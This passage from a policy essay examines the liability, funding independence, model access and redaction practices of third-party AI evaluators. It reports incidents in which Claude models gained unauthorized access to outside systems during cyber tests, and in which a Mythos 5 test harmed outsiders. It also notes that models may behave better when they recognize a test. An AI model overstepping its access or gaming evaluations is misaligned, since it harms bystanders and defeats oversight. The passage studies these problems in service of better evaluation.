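Developers could compensate evaluators in the same way if a clean report won them customers or cheaper insurance. A nonprofit that refuses payment could not accept the compensation without changing its policy. It could buy insurance from donations, give up issuing clean reports, or publish general research without assessing particular models. Large consultancies such as Accenture could absorb a $60 million judgment, and smaller evaluators might sell themselves to one. (Strict liability adds the adverse-selection problem, in which honest clients leave first.)

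Lawsuits can destroy a large firm as well. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, went bankrupt in 1990 with many claims pending against it. American companies could still find other auditors, but AI would suffer much more from losing one or two of the organizations that understand deceptive models. Replacing them would take a long time. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team.

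A smaller market would also make evaluators more dependent on individual developers. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The rule is sensible but hard to satisfy when the evaluator needs the developer's model and computers to do any work.

An evaluator that charges no fees can still depend on money from developers' employees. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of it was unrestricted donations, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. Transluce excludes anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. These precautions address individual conflicts, but they can't remove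 the organization's own interest in continued donations from people who work at the companies it studies. Disclosing the percentages does let readers take that interest into account.

Depending on a developer doesn't always stop an evaluator from criticizing it. METR criticized an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access five months later. One example can't show how other developers would react, or how often evaluators soften findings before anyone outside sees them.

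### Pressure for access

A search duty could improve evaluators' access to models by making it risky for them to sign a report without adequate access. If no competent evaluator will issue a clean report after only querying the model, a developer that needs one will have to offer more access. Evaluators who agreed among themselves to refuse work below a minimum level of access could violate antitrust law, but a legal duty would give each of them a reason to refuse separately.

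The pressure depends on the developer needing the report and not finding an evaluator with lower standards. Several companies, including Anthropic, have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that alone does not determine how much those outsiders may see. Illinois's compulsory audits should create more pressure from 2028.

Legislators could help by specifying the access evaluators get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what this means in practice. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, recommends shared access levels, from querying a model to inspecting its internals.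 An evaluator's contract and report could then name the level. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none.

More access to developers' secrets makes an evaluator a more attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. A search duty would add costs like this for every evaluator that needs developers' secrets, and small evaluators would find them hardest to afford.

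### Who gets to see the evidence

Deep access doesn't help readers much if the evaluator can't explain what it found. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November report give some reason for doubt. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had trouble describing some redactions without revealing what they covered.

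Redactions don't always matter this much. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the November redactions. On December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

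Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact gives up too much on safety. That seems too strict, since some details could help a competitor or an attacker. But readers have to trust the company's reason for each redaction and the evaluator's judgment of evidence readers can't see.

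Confidentiality may also keep a customer from knowing enough to allege that the evaluator was careless, although an American court can order the parties to a lawsuit to share secret documents under restrictions. Under a search duty, a prudent evaluator would insist that its contract let it use the redacted evidence to defend itself, and that someone keep a complete copy.

### When the testing does the damage

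Searching for concealment usually requires more realistic tests, which can hurt people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They were running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

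Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and found three. It had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR, which is a modest argument for giving outside evaluators access to records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

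Test designers sometimes give a model internet access deliberately, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its test of Mythos 5, which also affected outsiders. Anthropic says this was normal for the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. METR, by contrast, reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

An outsider harmed by a test would have a stronger claim than a customer who relied on a clean report, because the evaluator's own activity would have caused the damage. Courts impose a duty more readily for causing harm than for failing to discover it. The claim could be complicated if one company built the test, another ran it and a third supplied the model. An insurance policy written for mistaken advice might not cover damage that a model does during a test.

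Under the Hand formula, possible harm to outsiders is part of the cost of a check. If a realistic test had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $5 million of damage (invented figures again), that risk would add $5,000 to the cost of a $100,000 check, which would rarely justify skipping it. If a test did damage as often as the Mythos 5 test did (in 9 of 43 runs), running it without isolation would be very hard to defend. Isolating a model and confirming that the isolation works is a well-understood precaution, much closer to the tugs' radios than any method of finding hidden sabotage is.

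Isolation also has a drawback, because a model may recognize a closed environment as a test and behave better in it. A search duty would give evaluators a reason to make the environment more open, but the risk of harming outsiders would give them a reason to keep it closed. They could reduce this conflict by using convincing simulated services and reading records of the model's ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a 2024 workshop where participants pointed out that AI evaluators have weaker legal protection than software security researchers. If legislators provide that protection, they should limit it to claims by the company that made the model, so that bystanders can still recover their losses if a test damages their systems.
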